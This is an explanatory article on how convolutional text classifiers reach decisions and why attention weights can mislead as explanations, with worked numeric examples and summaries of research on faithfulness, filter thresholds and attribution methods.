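# Explaining the decisions of convolutional text classifiers, and the limits of attention weights as explanations

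## How a convolutional text classifier works and what explaining it means

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a product review to "positive" or "negative", or a hospital discharge summary to "diabetes" or "no diabetes". A convolutional neural network, one kind of machine-learning model for this task, slides a set of small learned patterns over the text, scores how well each pattern matches each short run of words, and computes class probabilities from those scores. Engineers first built such networks for images. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) showed that a simple version with a single convolutional layer improved on the best published results in four of seven sentence-classification tasks.

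A convolutional text classifier outputs a class and a probability but gives no reason for its decision. Many text classifiers also contain an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each position in the text, and developers have often shown users these weights as the reason for a decision. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether the weights really explain the decisions. Most of the debate concerned recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary, and how much of it applies to convolutional networks is a separate question.

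Convolutional networks are no longer the usual choice for text classification. Most of it now appears to run on encoder-only transformers, the family of the 2018 language model BERT. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) describes them as prevalent in industry and as the majority of model downloads, a rough proxy for use, from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository. Large language models can also classify text when prompted with the list of classes, but they are slow. On parliamentary speeches, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) measured 0.02 seconds per text for a fine-tuned BERT-like model, which also had one of the highest scores, and 5.5 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports about 84 to 93 texts a second for the encoder ModernBERT and at most about 5 for large language models. *Cost-Aware Model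 Selection for Text Classification* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier comparisons, and *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) defends a much older word-counting method wherever labelled data already exist. Convolutional networks appear in recent papers mainly as an earlier-generation baseline, as in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026), and in a few niches. One is the detection of malicious web addresses, where short character patterns are highly informative. Dubey and Srivastava (2025), in *Phishing Detection System*, give a character-level convolutional network 60% of the weight in the final prediction and a model built on hand-designed features the other 40%. Transformers are appearing there too. *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection Via Token-Contrastive Representation Enhancement and Multi-Granularity Fusion*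 (2025) credits the convolutional detector URLNet with inspiring many successors, but uses a BERT-type encoder.

### From words to a class probability

The one-layer network is small enough to work through by hand. This example uses a network with two patterns and two classes to classify the review "the film is not good". The numbers are invented, but the formulas follow *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018).

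The network first replaces every word with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Kim used lists of 300 numbers, which other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News so that related words lie close together. This closeness is a poor guide to sentiment. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" until further training on movie reviews changed it to "terrible". For the example, let $d = 2$, with "not" = (2, 0), "good" = (0, 1), and (0, 0) for each of "the", "film" and "is".

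Next come the filters, as the literature calls the learned patterns. A filter of width $k$ covers $k$ neighbouring words at a time, and a run of that many words is an n-gram. The filter consists of $k \times d$ numbers, one block of $d$ for each slot in the run. Its score for an n-gram is an inner product: multiply each number in the n-gram's vectors by the number in the same place in the filter, and add up the results. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $\mathbf{f}_j$ the $j$-th filter, then

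$$\mathbf{u}_i = [\mathbf{w}_i; \ldots; \mathbf{w}_{i+k-1}], \qquad F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle .$$

A text of $n$ words contains $n - k + 1$ n-grams, so with $k = 3$ the review has three. Let filter 1 have the blocks (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and filter 2 the blocks (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). For "is not good", "not" in the middle slot contributes 2 to filter 1's score and "good" in the last slot contributes 1, for a total of 3.

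| n-gram | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the film is | 0 | 0 |
| film is not | 1 | 0 |
| is not good | 3 | 1 |

Max-pooling then keeps the highest score in each column and drops the rest:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Kim adds a constant to each score and applies ReLU before taking the maximum. This makes no substantive difference, because ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. Here the pooled vector is (3, 1). Both numbers come from "is not good", so the other two n-grams have no further influence on the outcome. Pooling also turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, with one number per filter. Kim's network had 100 filters for each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, so it reduced every sentence to 300 numbers.

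The last step is a linear layer, a table of weights $\mathbf{W}$ with one row per class. Multiplying each row by the pooled vector gives each class a raw score, its logit. Let the row for "negative" be (1, −0.5) and the row for "positive" (−0.5, 1). The logits are then 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for negative and −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 for positive. The softmax function turns logits $z_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

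$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}} .$$

The network's answer is "negative", with probability 0.953.

A real network of this design is hard to explain, even though all of its arithmetic is visible. It has hundreds of filters, the numbers in a word vector have no labels, and a single filter may respond to several unrelated kinds of phrase. If the network has only one linear layer after pooling, an analyst can read from $\mathbf{W}$ exactly how much each pooled score counts towards each class. This no longer works if there is another layer between the pooled scores and the final layer. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) uses such a layer, with 150 units.

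### Attention in place of max-pooling

Max-pooling is one way to condense many positions into one vector. The second most common way, according to Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), is to average the scores, so that every position counts equally. Attention also takes an average, but with unequal weights that the network computes separately for each text.

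Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the mechanism in a form that fits several kinds of network. An encoder turns the text into a series of vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{h}_T$, one for each position. In the example the encoder is the convolution, and the vectors are the rows of the table above: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 1). A small scoring function gives each position a number $e_t$. A common choice is

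$$e_t = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{W}_1 \mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{W}_2 \mathbf{Q}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ are learned and $\mathbf{Q}$ is a query, for instance the vector of a question that the text should answer. A plain classifier has no question, so the score can depend on the position's own vector alone. (Some medical models compute a separate set of weights for each label.) Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights set the average:

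$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{e_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{e_s}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t .$$

The final layer takes $\mathbf{h}_\alpha$ as input in place of the pooled vector. Suppose the three position scores are 0, 1 and 2. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the averaged vector is about (2.24, 0.67). From this vector, the same linear layer gives "negative" a probability of 0.91.

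Max-pooling takes the highest score for each filter separately, so in a longer review filter 1's score might come from the opening words and filter 2's from the last ones. Attention instead applies a single set of weights to whole position vectors, and every position keeps some weight, however small.

The weight of 0.67 in the example belongs to the whole n-gram "is not good", so it does not separate "not" from "good". Jain and Wallace mainly studied a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so any word may influence the vector at any position. They also tested a convolutional encoder with 64 filters at each of four widths (1, 3, 5 and 7 words). In that encoder, the vector at one position draws on at most seven words, although a display that colours the text by attention weight would colour only one. Because this mixing is limited, results about recurrent networks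 do not automatically apply to convolutional ones.

The attention layer can also come before the convolution, where its weights rescale the word vectors and the filters score the rescaled vectors. Each weight then belongs to a single word, but the filters and pooling still process the weighted vectors before the classifier reaches a decision.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explaining a trained network can mean describing what it has learned in general or how it arrived at one output for one text. Jacovi and colleagues call the first model interpretability and the second prediction interpretability. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the resulting explanations global and local. For the toy network, a global explanation might be that filter 1 responds to negated praise and raises the score for "negative". A local explanation would identify the words in this review that led to the network's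 answer. Attention weights are local, since they change with every text.

A local explanation can be good in two senses, and much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose that unhappy reviewers in a training set happened to write "film" and happy ones "movie", and a network learned to rely on that difference. An explanation that highlights "not good" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight "film", which most readers would think was an error.

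Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They argue that a convincing explanation that is wrong about the model may be the worst case, worse than an explanation nobody believes.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights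 reflected what the model had used.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature, but they identified three assumptions on which existing tests rest. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second applies the same idea to inputs, so similar texts with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that some parts of a text matter more than others and contribute independently. On that assumption, one can test a heatmap, which colours each word by its score, by erasing the supposedly important words and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three assumptions. Independence looks especially doubtful for a phrase like "not good", in which the effect of each word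 depends on the other.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from what the model does somewhere, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. This seems the right standard for attention weights, and it makes the type of encoder natural to vary.

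### Gradient and leave-one-out scores

To judge attention weights, researchers needed something to compare them with. The two simplest options are attribution methods, which score each input word by its importance to a prediction. Neither requires an attention layer.

The gradient score measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In Jain and Wallace's version, each word is represented by an input with the value 1, and the word's score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to that input. They hold the attention weights fixed during the calculation, so the score measures the effect of a small change to the word when its share of attention stays the same.

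The leave-one-out score is cruder. Delete the word, run the network again, and record how far the output moves. Jain and Wallace measure the movement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

$$\Delta\hat{y}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{c} \left| \hat{y}_c(\mathbf{x}_{-t}) - \hat{y}_c(\mathbf{x}) \right| ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{-t}$ is the text without its $t$-th word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had used a close relative, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct class. Their version keeps the sign, and so it can reveal words whose removal improves the prediction. Both of Jain and Wallace's scores discard the sign, which puts them on the same footing as attention weights, since those are never negative.

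The two scores disagree even on the toy network with max-pooling. Deleting "not" leaves "the film is good", for which the network gives each class exactly 0.5, so the leave-one-out score of "not" is 0.453. Deleting "good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.953 to 0.818, a score of 0.135. The other three words score zero. The gradient score is 0.136 for "not" and zero for every other word. It is zero for "good" because a slightly stronger "good" raises both filters' scores by the same amount, and the two effects cancel in the linear layer. Deleting "good", however, shortens the sentence and removes the n-gram "is not good", so "not" no longer stands in the middle slot, where filter 1 responds to it most. Neither score is wrong, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change and leave-one-out measures that of a large one. But if two reasonable measures can differ on a five-word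 sentence, a mismatch between attention weights and either measure should be interpreted with care. Jain and Wallace themselves say that neither measure should count as ground truth.

### Why attention weights passed for explanations

Attention weights are more convenient than these scores. The network computes them anyway, whereas a leave-one-out analysis needs an extra run for every word. That is practical for a tweet, but the discharge summaries in Jain and Wallace's data averaged roughly 2,000 words. Attention weights are also easy to display, because each position has one non-negative number and the numbers sum to one. A reader can easily take a weight of 0.67 to mean 67% of the reason. Unlike scores computed afterwards, the weights are also part of the network's calculation, because it multiplies each position's vector by its weight before producing an answer.

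The displays also often look right. Jain and Wallace show a heatmap for a negative movie review in which the word "waste" stands out, and they grant that it is tempting to think this word largely explains the classification. They quote Li and colleagues to sum up the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They list half a dozen papers that make similar claims, and add that one of the two researchers had made such a claim himself in work on convolutional text classifiers.

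The quotation omits the end of the original sentence, where Li and colleagues qualify the claim as holding at least for tasks in which parts of the output line up with parts of the input, such as machine translation and summarization. They make the claim in passing, in a paper about a different method, erasure, which they recommend partly because it works for tasks that attention does not suit well. The qualification matters for classifiers because their output doesn't line up with the input in this way. A translation system with attention produces a new set of weights for each word it outputs, so a bilingual reader can check whether the weights for "chien" fall on "dog". A classifier outputs one label for the whole text, and no word in a review corresponds to "negative" as "dog" does to "chien", so a reader can't check the weights this way. The wider claim, that the words with high weights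 are responsible for the output, had to be tested in some other way, and as far as Jain and Wallace knew in 2019, nobody had formally done so.

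## What the filters and the pooling step respond to

An attention layer on top of a convolution averages filter scores, so interpreting its weights requires knowing what those scores represent. Jacovi and colleagues studied the scores in one-layer networks with max-pooling. They trained the networks to tell positive from negative reviews in three datasets: MR (about 10,000 sentences and snippets from movie reviews), Elec (225,000 Amazon reviews of electronic products) and Yelp (almost 600,000 business reviews). Each word vector had 50 numbers, and each network had 10 or 50 filters, which were two, three or four words wide.

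### Why a text filter cannot be drawn

Researchers can often see what a unit in an image network responds to by starting from an image and changing its pixels in small steps that raise the unit's score, until a pattern such as stripes appears. The result is still an image. On a text network, the same procedure produces vectors, and few of the possible vectors correspond to real words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies the procedure to BERT and also has to produce vectors first, then compare them with those of real words.

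Poerner and colleagues partly solved this problem by optimising a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and gradually forcing each slot towards a single word. For one unit this gave "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which scored 64.46. The best five-word run in their corpus, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", scored 48.44. The unit evidently responds to food, but the optimised phrase is not one that anybody would write. Their network was recurrent, but convolutional networks have the same difficulty with discrete words.

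The usual alternative is to search a large set of texts for the n-grams that a filter scores highest, and Jacovi and colleagues began with this method. The search can only find n-grams that appear in those texts. Poerner and colleagues describe a unit that responded to both horse racing and motorbike racing, but the corpus search showed only horse racing.

### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Max-pooling keeps a filter's highest-scoring n-gram even if nothing in the review resembles the filter's pattern, unless the score is negative. Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram deliberate if pooling keeps it because the filter scored it highly, and accidental if pooling keeps it only because everything else scored lower. Earlier explanations of convolutional classifiers highlighted both kinds without distinguishing them.

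To separate them, Jacovi and colleagues look for a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to a class, the one to which the linear layer gives its score the largest weight: $c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$ for filter $j$. They then run the network on many texts. For each text $i$ they record the pooled score $p_j^i$ and check whether the predicted class $c^i$ is the filter's own class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of agreement among the texts that reach it:

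$$\mathrm{purity}(j,t) = \frac{|\{i : p_j^i \ge t \ \text{and}\ c^i = c_j\}|}{|\{i : p_j^i \ge t\}|} .$$

Suppose a filter for "positive" scores 2 or more in 400 reviews, and the network calls 300 of those reviews positive. The purity at $t = 2$ is 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues take the lowest threshold that reaches a chosen purity, and found a purity of 0.75 worked well.

The idea was tested by setting every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero and measuring accuracy again. On MR, at a purity of 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. The reported results on Elec are similar. One filter in the MR network lost 99.99% of its values, so that filter was evidently unnecessary.

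A display that highlights every n-gram max-pooling selects will therefore contain a lot of noise, some of it misleading. Jacovi and colleagues show a ten-filter network classifying a favourable Elec review that ends "nice looking and offers good protection". Six of the ten filters belonged to the negative class, and max-pooling had to select an n-gram for each of them. For one, it selected "good protection". Someone shown all ten n-grams with their classes would conclude that "good protection" was evidence for the negative class. The thresholds are meant to remove such n-grams from the explanation.

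The 44% figure has limits, however. Purity is a correlation, since it measures how often a filter agrees with the final decision. A value below the threshold still moved the logits a little before it was removed. Individual predictions may also have changed even though accuracy stayed stable, because some reviews may have switched from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The share also depends on the network. Jacovi and colleagues point out that with more filters, each one agrees less often with the joint decision, so the same purity requirement discards more.

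### One score per word

A filter's score for an n-gram is an inner product, so it splits exactly into one score per word. Write $\mathbf{f}_j^{(s)}$ for the filter's block of numbers in slot $s$. Then

$$\langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle = \sum_{s=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+s-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(s)} \rangle .$$

The table gives the word scores from one filter of the Elec network for five n-grams that differ only in the middle word.

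| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.3 | −1.66 | 2.8 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.3 | −1.88 | 2.8 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.3 | −2.82 | 2.8 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

"Good" adds 2.8 in every row, whatever comes before it. Words therefore contribute independently within a single filter, even in a phrase like "not good", where that assumption seemed doubtful. They become dependent in the pooling step, because the 2.8 counts only if the whole n-gram scores higher than every other n-gram in the review, and "not" can lower its score enough to prevent that.

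A word's score also depends on its slot. In the same filter, "not" scores −3.4 in the middle, −2.6 at the start ("not very satisfied") and −2.49 at the end ("'m really not").

### Several patterns in one filter, and words that suppress it

A filter's score for an n-gram is the sum of its scores for the word in each slot, so choosing the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary for each slot gives the filter's ideal n-gram. For one Elec filter, this is the unnatural phrase "saves delight invaluable", which scores 2.52 + 2.29 + 4.19 = 9.0. The highest-scoring n-gram in actual text was "still working perfect", with 6.42. Averaged over all filters in that network, the best natural n-gram scored 30% below the best possible one.

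Part of the gap is noise. The word "crt" (an old type of screen) scores 2.1 in the first slot of that filter, among the highest of any word. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that "crt" rarely or never appears next to words that score well in the other two slots, so the pooling step almost never selects n-grams containing it and training does not correct the score. They note that someone could exploit this by adding a few strange n-grams to a text to push filters beyond their normal range and cause an error, but they did not test this.

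They also propose two more interesting reasons. One is that a filter may detect several patterns, each using different slots. To check this, they grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their word scores, using a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. One filter in the Yelp network split into two groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", and its average word scores rose from slot to slot (0.75, 1.97, 2.79). The other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong", and most of their score came from the first two slots (2.87, 2.17, 0.12).

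The second group counts towards "positive" because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly write "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't", and the negation lies just outside the filter's three-word window. Highlighting "go wrong" as a reason for a positive verdict would therefore be faithful but not plausible, since the phrase looks like a mistake without the negation.

It is less clear how common such mixed filters are. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg write that filters often have several patterns, but the clusters they print come from one filter. In the notes to their published code, they add that clustering "is not an exact science" and that they had not tested the code extensively on more than two classes.

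The other reason for the gap is that a slot may rule words out. Jacovi and colleagues looked for n-grams that differ by one word from a high-scoring n-gram but score below the threshold. Sometimes a weak word has replaced a strong one. In the cases that interested them more, a word with a strongly negative score has cancelled out the others. To identify these cases, they leave out the negative word scores and check whether the n-gram would then pass the threshold. "Is not good" scores 1.7 and would score 5.1 without the −3.4 for "not", so if the filter's threshold lies between those two numbers, "not" has suppressed the phrase.

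This makes predictions harder to explain. In the toy network of the previous section, a filter matched "not good" directly and raised the score for "negative", so the negation was visible among the pooled n-grams. In the Elec example, "not" instead lowers the activation of a positive filter. Another n-gram in the review will often score higher on that filter, and the pooled vector then contains no trace of "not", even though deleting the word might change the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose marking suppressed phrases separately, next to the n-grams that pass their thresholds. To explain the whole network, they propose summarizing each filter by listing its class, its threshold, the groups of n-grams that activate it and the near-identical phrases that do not. In later experiments, people read summaries of filters and switched off the filters that looked wrong.

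### Where the exact account ends

With a single convolutional layer, max-pooling and one linear layer, the split by word extends all the way to the logits. Let $i_j$ be the position at which filter $j$ has its highest score. Leaving constants aside, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_{j:\, p_j > 0} W_{cj} \sum_{s=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i_j+s-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(s)} \rangle .$$

Each term belongs to one word and one filter. In the toy review "the film is not good", the logit for "negative" is 2.5, with 2 from "not" and 0.5 from "good". The logit for "positive" is −0.5, with −1 from "not" and 0.5 from "good". "Good" adds the same amount to both logits, so the difference of 3 between them comes from "not".

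This agrees with the gradient score but not with leave-one-out, because the sum is exact only for the unmodified text, and a deletion may change the positions $i_j$.

Extra layers break the account in two places. The first is below the pooling step, where designers may stack several convolutions. A second layer of width $k$ reads $k$ neighbouring outputs of the first, whose windows overlap, so it adds $k - 1$ words to what one score can depend on. With $L$ layers the span is

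$$1 + L(k - 1)$$

words: 3, 5 and 7 words for one, two and three layers of width 3, and 21 words for ten. If designers also put pooling between the layers, the span grows faster.

Designers put a ReLU between stacked convolutions, so the upper layer's score can't be split exactly into word scores that are independent of the rest of the n-gram. A word's effect on the upper layer depends on whether the lower-layer score it contributes to is above zero, which depends on the neighbouring words. Without the ReLU, two stacked convolutions would be equivalent to one wider filter, whose score would still split by word despite the longer span.

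If only a linear layer follows the pooling step, a filter pushes towards the same class in every text. If a layer with ReLU comes in between, the filter may push towards one class in one review and the opposite class in the next. Jacovi and colleagues say only that it then becomes much harder to tell how each filter contributes. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more precise answer. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given text. As long as the combination stays the same, the layers after pooling compute a linear function, whose weights can be read like those of a single linear layer. With $h$ hidden units there are up to $2^h$ combinations, each with its own linear model.

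With 30 hidden units, about a billion linear models are possible, but few occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained a network with 150 filters on 20,000 Yelp reviews and found 621 linear models. A small penalty on the weights of the hidden units cut this to 25. With a larger penalty, only six remained, three of which each applied to a single test review, and accuracy was still 90.67%, against 90.7% without any penalty. The filters with the largest weights were mostly the same in all six. In this case, at least, the hidden layer made the network look much more complex but added almost nothing else. For deeper networks that can't be simplified this way, researchers use general attribution methods instead.

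### Shuffled filters

If a filter's slots matter as much as the Elec examples suggest, rearranging them should hurt the network's performance. Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, tested this on 50,000 IMDb movie reviews. Their network had two convolutional layers of width 5, with pooling after each, so the exact account does not cover it. The first layer had 32 filters, each with five blocks of numbers, one per slot. Marzban and Crick shuffled the trained first layer's blocks, either within each filter or across all 160. They then froze the layer and trained the rest of the network from scratch. For comparison, they also froze a first layer of random numbers.

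| First layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained, unshuffled | 83.19% |
| Blocks shuffled within each filter | 81.37% |
| Blocks shuffled across filters | 78.45% |
| Random numbers | 67.93% |

The trained layer is worth about 15 percentage points more than a random one. Marzban and Crick attribute roughly two thirds of this to the values in the filters and one third to their order, on the strength of the shuffle across filters. But that shuffle also destroys the grouping of blocks into filters. The shuffle within filters is the cleaner test of word order, and it cost only 1.82 points, or about an eighth of the layer's contribution. (With some 5,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the loss is small but probably real.)

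Marzban and Crick's experiment shows that, for sentiment in long reviews, a network can get most of its accuracy from which words occur near each other, without much regard to their sequence. It does not show that order hardly matters inside a filter. The later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters, and the network might well have done much worse without retraining. Marzban and Crick had also removed stop words, the very common words that many language programs discard before training. If their list included "not" and "no", as such lists often do, the phrases that depend most on order were gone before training began.

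Another of their experiments supports this. They ranked all 23,363 words in the vocabulary by total score across all slots of all first-layer filters. This total ignores word order and which class each filter favours. New networks trained on only the top 5% of words reached 84.42%, compared with 85.33% for the full vocabulary. Networks trained on a random 5% reached 64.29%, and those trained on everything except the top 5% reached 74.52%.

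### Units in deeper and more recent networks

A filter of width 3 receives only three words at a time, so it is hardly surprising that it detects three-word phrases. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which reports n-gram detectors in far larger transformer models, calls the earlier finding for small convolutional classifiers "an almost trivial observation". The thresholds and the suppressed phrases are more informative, as is the question of what units respond to when several layers separate them from the words.

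Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, studied deep convolutional networks that read text letter by letter, for classification and for translation. For each unit, they collected the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and broke them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it filled a text of normal length ("the ball the ball the ball") and assigned to the unit the three that activated it most. One unit in the lowest layer of a classifier responded to years such as 1999 and 1969. Units in the lowest layers were assigned fewer phrases than those in higher layers, which Na and colleagues attributed to the lowest layers' short context. Some units in higher layers seemed to respond to something more abstract. The phrases assigned to one, including "very disappointing" and "absolute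 worst place", had little in common except a negative tone.

The method assigns three phrases to every unit, even if the unit doesn't respond selectively to them, so the lists alone are weak evidence of what the units detect. Na and colleagues therefore also compared activations. Texts made of repeated phrases activated the units far more than sentences without the phrases did, while ordinary sentences that contained a phrase showed a smaller effect. The result for ordinary sentences is the better guide to how the units respond to real input, because the repeated texts are no more natural than "saves delight invaluable".

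More recent work on convolutional text models often uses them to study texts. *Corpus-driven analysis using Convolutional Neural Networks with Multi-Head Attention* (2025) proposes combining convolution with attention for humanities researchers who need an interpretable classifier. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) use the network's filters to find phrases that may influence how people react to a text. One of their experiments has a known right answer, which is rare in this field. They took 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese platform Weibo and ran them through a content filter made by the company Baidu, which flags posts that contain blacklisted phrases and reports those phrases. They gave the network only the posts and whether Baidu had flagged them.

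The convolutional classifier reached 87% accuracy, and the top phrases of its filters pointed to five of the commonly blacklisted phrases, including "Provincial party secretary" and the name Jiang Chaoliang. A simple regression on n-grams found three of the five, and a topic model did not clearly match any. Several filters learned the same phrase, even though Ayers and colleagues penalised such duplication during training.

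Ayers and colleagues' second experiment, on complaints to an American consumer agency, is harder to judge because it had no answer key. The task was to predict whether a company had replied on time. They labelled one filter "credit disputes" from fragments such as "they were entered as if" and "items are blended into my". It had one of the largest positive weights in the final layer, but the estimated effect of its score on timely replies was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.10. The sensible label and large weight therefore did not show that the filter mattered for the outcome.

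Ayers and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. Their filters slide over vectors from a small BERT model, and each vector already carries information from the rest of the post. A filter's score can therefore depend on text outside the span given by the formula. The five-token phrase that a researcher reads off may be only part of what the filter responded to, and it is hard to check how much the rest of the post affected the score.

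## Why an attention weight is not the same as a contribution

In the simplest convolutional classifier with attention, the arithmetic after the convolution is short enough to show exactly what an attention weight leaves out. The attention layer averages the position vectors $\mathbf{h}_t$ with weights $\alpha_t$, and a linear layer turns the average into logits. With two classes, the softmax function depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a single number decides the outcome. Call this number $z$, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", and let $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ be the difference between the two rows of the linear layer's table. Leaving constants aside,

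$$z = \boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t .$$

The network answers "positive" if $z$ is above zero. The class score $s_t$ is the logit the network would compute if position $t$ had all the attention. Sun and Lu (2020) use the same decomposition in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* and call $s_t$ a polarity score. The contribution of a position is the product $\alpha_t s_t$. A heatmap of attention weights shows $\alpha_t$ but not the size or sign of $s_t$.

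Ignoring the class scores sometimes does little harm. In the toy review "the film is not good", the three n-grams have weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 and class scores of 0, −1.5 and −3. Multiplying each weight by its class score gives 0, −0.37 and −2.00, so the weights rank the n-grams correctly, although "is not good" supplies 84% of the total rather than 67%.

### A worked example

The ranking can also be wrong. Take a text with four attended positions and these invented numbers:

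| Position | Weight $\alpha_t$ | Class score $s_t$ | Product $\alpha_t s_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −3.0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | −0.57 |

The logit is −0.57, so the network predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.64. A heatmap would colour position 1 most strongly, but position 1 moves the logit slightly towards "positive".

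Removing positions one at a time confirms this. Researchers usually set the position's weight to zero and rescale the others so that they again sum to one. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way the network never encountered in training, as Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, point out. After the removal of position $r$ the logit is

$$z_{-r} = \frac{z - \alpha_r s_r}{1 - \alpha_r} .$$

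Removing position 1 gives a score of −0.69 / 0.40 = −1.725, and the probability of "negative" rises to 0.85. Removing position 2 gives 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24, which flips the decision to "positive". Removing position 3 or 4 gives about −0.64 or −0.65, so the decision stays "negative". Position 2 is the only position whose removal changes the decision, yet it has less than half the attention weight of position 1, which has the highest.

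Removing position $r$ changes the logit by $z_{-r} - z = \alpha_r (z - s_r)/(1 - \alpha_r)$, so the direction of the change depends on whether $s_r$ is above or below $z$, the weighted average of all the class scores. A position with a class score of −0.3 would favour "negative" by itself, but removing it from a text with a logit of −0.57 would make the logit more negative, because its attention would go to positions whose scores are more negative on average.

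### How often the highest weight points the wrong way

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens in trained networks. For each input, they removed the part with the largest absolute explanation score and compared the network's confidence in its original answer before and after. A positive score implies that confidence should fall, so they counted a rise as a violation. Position 1 in the worked example would be a violation, because removing it raises confidence in "negative" from 0.64 to 0.85. They averaged over three ways of removing a word: cutting it from the text, replacing it with a placeholder, and setting its attention weight to zero.

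Liu and colleagues tested convolutional and recurrent encoders on seven text datasets, each with two kinds of attention, and two non-transformer attention models that answer questions about images. On average across all of these, the highest attention weight indicated the wrong direction of effect on the output in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes for transformers, reduced the rate only to 24.4%, because a length has no sign. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced it to 6.9%.

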